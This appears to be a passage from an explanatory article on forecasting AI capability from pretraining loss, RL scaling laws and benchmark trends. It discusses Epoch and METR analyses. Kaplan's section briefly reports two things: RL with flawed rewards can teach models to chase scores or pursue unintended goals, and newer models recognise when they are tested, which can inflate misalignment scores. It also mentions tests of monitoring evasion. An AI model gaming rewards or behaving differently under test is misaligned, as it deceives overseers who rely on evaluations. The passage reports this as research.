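Kaplan considers loss useful for research but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most direct drawback is the effect of RL. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on AECI.

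His next objection is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Developers normally want a low loss, but under a limit they would benefit from one that looked high. A company could, for example, leave some code out of its training data until after the official measurement.

Finally, a limit on pretraining alone might push developers to rely more on RL. Flawed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals that its developers did not intend. Kaplan cites Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, on which a lower score is better:

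| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The scores improve as the pretrained model gets larger, which suggests more pretraining might make models safer in this respect. But Kaplan warns that newer models are also better at recognising when they are being tested, so part of the improvement may not be real.

IT之家 reports that he would use a combination of measures instead of a single loss threshold, including benchmark indices such as ECI, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, records of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors who work inside the company. He would also have developers wait before using a new model internally to build its successor.

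Kaplan and Pachocki agree on most of the facts, and neither would rely on loss alone. A developer can forecast loss before training starts, but can measure the model's score on the index only after post-training, when the model already exists. A limit on loss would have to allow for the gains from later RL.

The conversion from loss to ability may also change at lower losses. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to correspond to larger gains in intelligence near the floor. If so, a conversion fitted at a loss of 0.9 would underestimate the ability of models at 0.7.

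### Forecasting the gains from reinforcement learning

A forecast of the finished model's capability needs a second curve, for the gains from reinforcement learning (RL). This curve matters more as developers use more compute for RL. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used about 100,000 GPU-hours to train R1-Zero with RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute (a GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour). OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports both figures. That study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours and was mostly by researchers at Meta.

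Their formula gives the pass rate R as a function of RL compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues chose this S-shaped curve because it gave more stable fits than a power law. A power law can also exceed 100%, the upper limit of a pass rate.

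They randomly set aside 1,000 of about 53,000 mathematics problems and trained on the rest. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each of the 1,000 problems 16 times, and they recorded the average pass rate. They left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run, fitted the curve to the next part of the run and extended it.

In the largest test, the curve was fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and the run then continued to 100,000. The later pass rates followed the extended curve closely. The same was true of a larger mixture-of-experts model, where the fit used 16,000 GPU-hours and the run reached 45,000. These extrapolations cover a two- to threefold increase in compute, far less than the 300-fold forecasts of pretraining loss.

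The ceiling varied by about ±0.02 across three runs of the same recipe. A hypothetical curve with R₀ = 0.20, A = 0.60, B = 1 and C_mid = 4,000 GPU-hours shows how much that variation matters, and what happens if a forecaster instead uses a straight line in the logarithm of compute, as several later studies do.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | S-shaped curve | Straight line in log compute |
|---|---|---|
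| 2,000 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 4,000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 8,000 | 0.467 | 0.467 |
| 16,000 | 0.520 | 0.533 |
| 32,000 | 0.556 | 0.600 |
| 64,000 | 0.576 | 0.667 |

The two laws give the same values in the first three rows, so fitting those points can't distinguish them. They differ by about 1 point at twice the compute and by 9 points at eight times. Near the ceiling, an error of 0.02 also corresponds to a large difference in compute. On the S-shaped curve, doubling compute from 32,000 to 64,000 GPU-hours raises the pass rate by 0.02.

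#### What has to stay fixed

The formula assumes one base model and one set of training problems. It also assumes a fixed RL recipe, and Khatri and colleagues found that details of the recipe can move the ceiling:

- **Numerical precision.** Small mismatches between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can distort the updates. Using 32-bit numbers in the last layer raised the fitted ceiling of an early recipe from 0.52 to 0.61.
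- **Batch size.** Runs with small batches looked better at first, but runs with larger batches overtook them and had higher ceilings.
- **Length of reasoning.** Raising the limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but also led to a higher ceiling.

A developer who compared recipes only on short runs would have chosen the wrong batch size and length. Fitting the S-shaped curve can show this early if the recipe is stable. But some of the recipes broke down after about 4,000 GPU-hours, and no curve fitted to the data from before the breakdown could have predicted it.

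The forecasts also cover only problems of the same kind as the training problems. Pass rates on AIME rose consistently in the largest runs, but in runs with small batches, scores on outside tests stalled while the pass rate on the 1,000 held-out problems kept rising. A forecast of the held-out pass rate can therefore be accurate even when the model has stopped improving on outside tests.

#### Tests on other skills

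Many RL runs end before the curve flattens, which makes the ceiling hard to estimate. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with the straight line on two runs that started from Qwen3-14B, an open base model. One run trained on mathematics and the other on mathematics and code. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps, then continued the runs to step 350, by which point each had used almost twice as much compute as at step 200.

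Both laws explained over 99% of the variation in the fitted part on average. The mathematics run then continued along the straight line, but the mixed run flattened, so the S-shaped curve was closer and the straight line predicted scores that were too high. A forecaster could not have known from the fitted part which law to use.

Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all benchmarks. They were more erratic for coding and planning, partly because scores on single benchmarks fluctuate during RL. Training on one subject can also improve or worsen other skills. After RL on the same mathematics problems, the scores of Qwen and Google's open Gemma models moved in opposite directions on many tests outside mathematics.

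Cheng and colleagues attribute much of this to changes in how often a model chooses each of its existing strategies. On 240 questions, the number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. Performance on another task improves if the training problems favour a strategy it also needs, and falls if they favour a different one. Over a short stretch, this process looks much like either law, which may be why both fit well. But RL did more than remove strategies, since 12.7% of the answers after RL used one that did not appear in 16 attempts by the base model.

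Other researchers tested a narrower kind of forecast in 2026. Meta reported that training scores for its Muse Spark model rose in a straight line with the logarithm of RL steps. Tan and colleagues added model size and the amount of data to a law for mathematical reasoning. Cheng and colleagues point out that this law was tested only on problems from the same source as the training data.

#### A law that includes pretraining loss

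Khatri and colleagues left open how pretraining affects the RL curve. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this question using chess, where models can be small enough to train many times and a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then trained them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they used RL on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution.

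In total they tried 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, and fitted

Score = f(L) + g(N, T)·(log₁₀C − log₁₀C_ref)

Here L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens and C is the RL compute. The first term is the score at a fixed reference amount of RL compute, C_ref. The second term adds a fixed gain, set by g, for every tenfold increase in RL compute.

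Loss predicted the first term very well. At a reference compute of 10¹⁶ operations, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.93, and at 10²⁰ it was −0.99, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always went with a higher score. Loss predicted scores before RL less well. This fits Pachocki's view that RL brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining. The gain per tenfold increase in RL compute rose with the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84, so two models with the same loss can still improve at different rates during RL.

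The formula also accounts for Kaplan's figures. If two models have the same loss and both gain 0.06 per tenfold increase in RL compute, the one with 100 times as much RL compute will score 0.12 higher. Loss predicts the finished model's capability well when every model gets the same RL recipe and the same amount of RL. Shen and colleagues controlled both, but OpenAI changed both between GPT-4o and o3.

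The result also held for mathematics in a smaller test. Shen and colleagues took 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of text, and trained each with the same RL. Lower loss again predicted higher scores, and models pretrained for longer again improved faster. But this test covered only one model size. The chess law also held only on puzzles of medium difficulty, since strong models were already close to the top score on easy ones.

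RL also helped less when a model had several tries. With 16 attempts per puzzle, the larger chess models' success rate hardly changed during RL and sometimes fell, while more pretraining kept raising it. A developer who cares whether a model can solve a problem at all, and not just how often, may learn more from the loss.

### Benchmark indices against the calendar

Most outsiders know neither a company's loss nor its RL compute, so they forecast by extending the past trend of a benchmark index. In Epoch AI's public table, the best score was 109 in December 2021, 127 in April 2024 and 154 in November 2025. It rose by about 8 points a year up to April 2024 and about 17 points a year afterwards. Epoch fitted a trend to the best scores and found that growth sped up by 90% in April 2024. It reports a similar speed-up, of 40%, in the growth of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a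 model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

The dates are uncertain. Epoch places the time-horizon break in October 2024, shortly after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. But the LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* describes a fit that puts it in February or March 2024, and several models without built-in reasoning are on the faster trend. If that fit is right, reasoning models cannot be the whole cause of the speedup.

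#### Testing for a break

A trend can seem to bend by chance, and a more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as a simpler one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compared eight formulas, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a fixed date, by how well they predicted later results. Epoch fitted each formula to the early data, forecast the later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It mainly measured the error over the following six months. It also checked whether leaving out any single observation, or a tenth of the period, would change which formula predicted best.

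Epoch found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of the four measures (ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests). Two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate, and a forecast a few years ahead would depend heavily on the choice of curve.

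The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL has not focused on. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest speed-up would be hard to detect. The three measures that showed a speed-up mostly test programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. Epoch warns that other skills may not have improved as quickly.

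#### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic found a further speed-up in the company's own data, with AECI scores growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In passages quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The result depends partly on which models are in the data. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so outsiders who fit a line to released models would miss some of the change. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that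 it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

Another interpretation is that at least part of the acceleration is temporary. Developers began with very little RL, so they could increase it many times over without a much larger total compute budget. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

The figures above allow a rough estimate of this effect. DeepSeek's RL used 3.75% of its pretraining compute, so RL compute could grow 27-fold before the two are equal. Between o1 and o3, AECI rose by 6.5 points while RL compute grew about tenfold. If every tenfold increase adds 6.5 points, a 27-fold increase adds about 9, or a little over six months of progress at 17 points a year. This estimate combines data from two companies and attributes the whole gain from o1 to o3 to RL compute, though better methods must have contributed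 too. A one-off boost of that size could still make a trend line look steeper for a year or two.

This explanation fits 2024 better than late 2025. AI systems could do little research in early 2024, so their help is unlikely to explain the speed-up then. METR thinks AI assistance is probably the main cause of Anthropic's speed-up since October 2025. Compute has also grown steadily, which is evidence against a sudden expansion of RL. Better RL methods might still have a temporary effect.

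### Why loss and the indices broke trend at different times

OpenAI's loss and the benchmark indices have mostly changed pace at different times. The indices sped up in 2024, when the loss was almost flat. The loss began to fall steeply in early 2026, but neither ECI nor METR's own capability index, MCI, shows a break then. That is surprising if a lower loss makes a model more capable. METR did find faster growth at Anthropic, but this doesn't show whether OpenAI's drop in loss raised capability, because it concerns another company's models, including unreleased ones, and began several months before that drop.

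On 5 December 2026, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they distinguish the quality of the base model from how effectively a model uses additional output tokens. Progress in using tokens can raise benchmark scores while hardly changing the loss, which reflects only base model quality. ECI and MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so their scores reflect both kinds of progress.

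An invented example shows how the index could rise steadily even when the loss breaks its trend. Suppose that in 2025, better use of tokens adds 13 points and a slightly lower loss adds 2. In 2026, the loss falls much faster, which adds 10 points, and better use of tokens adds 5. The index rises by 15 points in both years.

The idea fits what happened at OpenAI, where the balance between the two kinds of progress shifted over time. It also fits the WeirdML result, since a test that restricts attempts and tools gives models fewer ways to benefit from extra output. But it would require the gains from using tokens to have slowed by about as much as the gains from pretraining sped up, which would be an awkward coincidence. Scoring the same models with a small, fixed limit on output tokens would be one way to test the hypothesis. If it is right, OpenAI's scores under that limit should show a clearer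 break in 2026 than ECI does.

METR offers this only as a possible explanation. On its *Notes* page, METR describes such posts as rough research updates and speculation, and Techkoll adds that they get less review than METR's main reports. Anthropic's loss also seems to fall faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. METR attributes this partly to Anthropic's loss having kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's stayed nearly flat.
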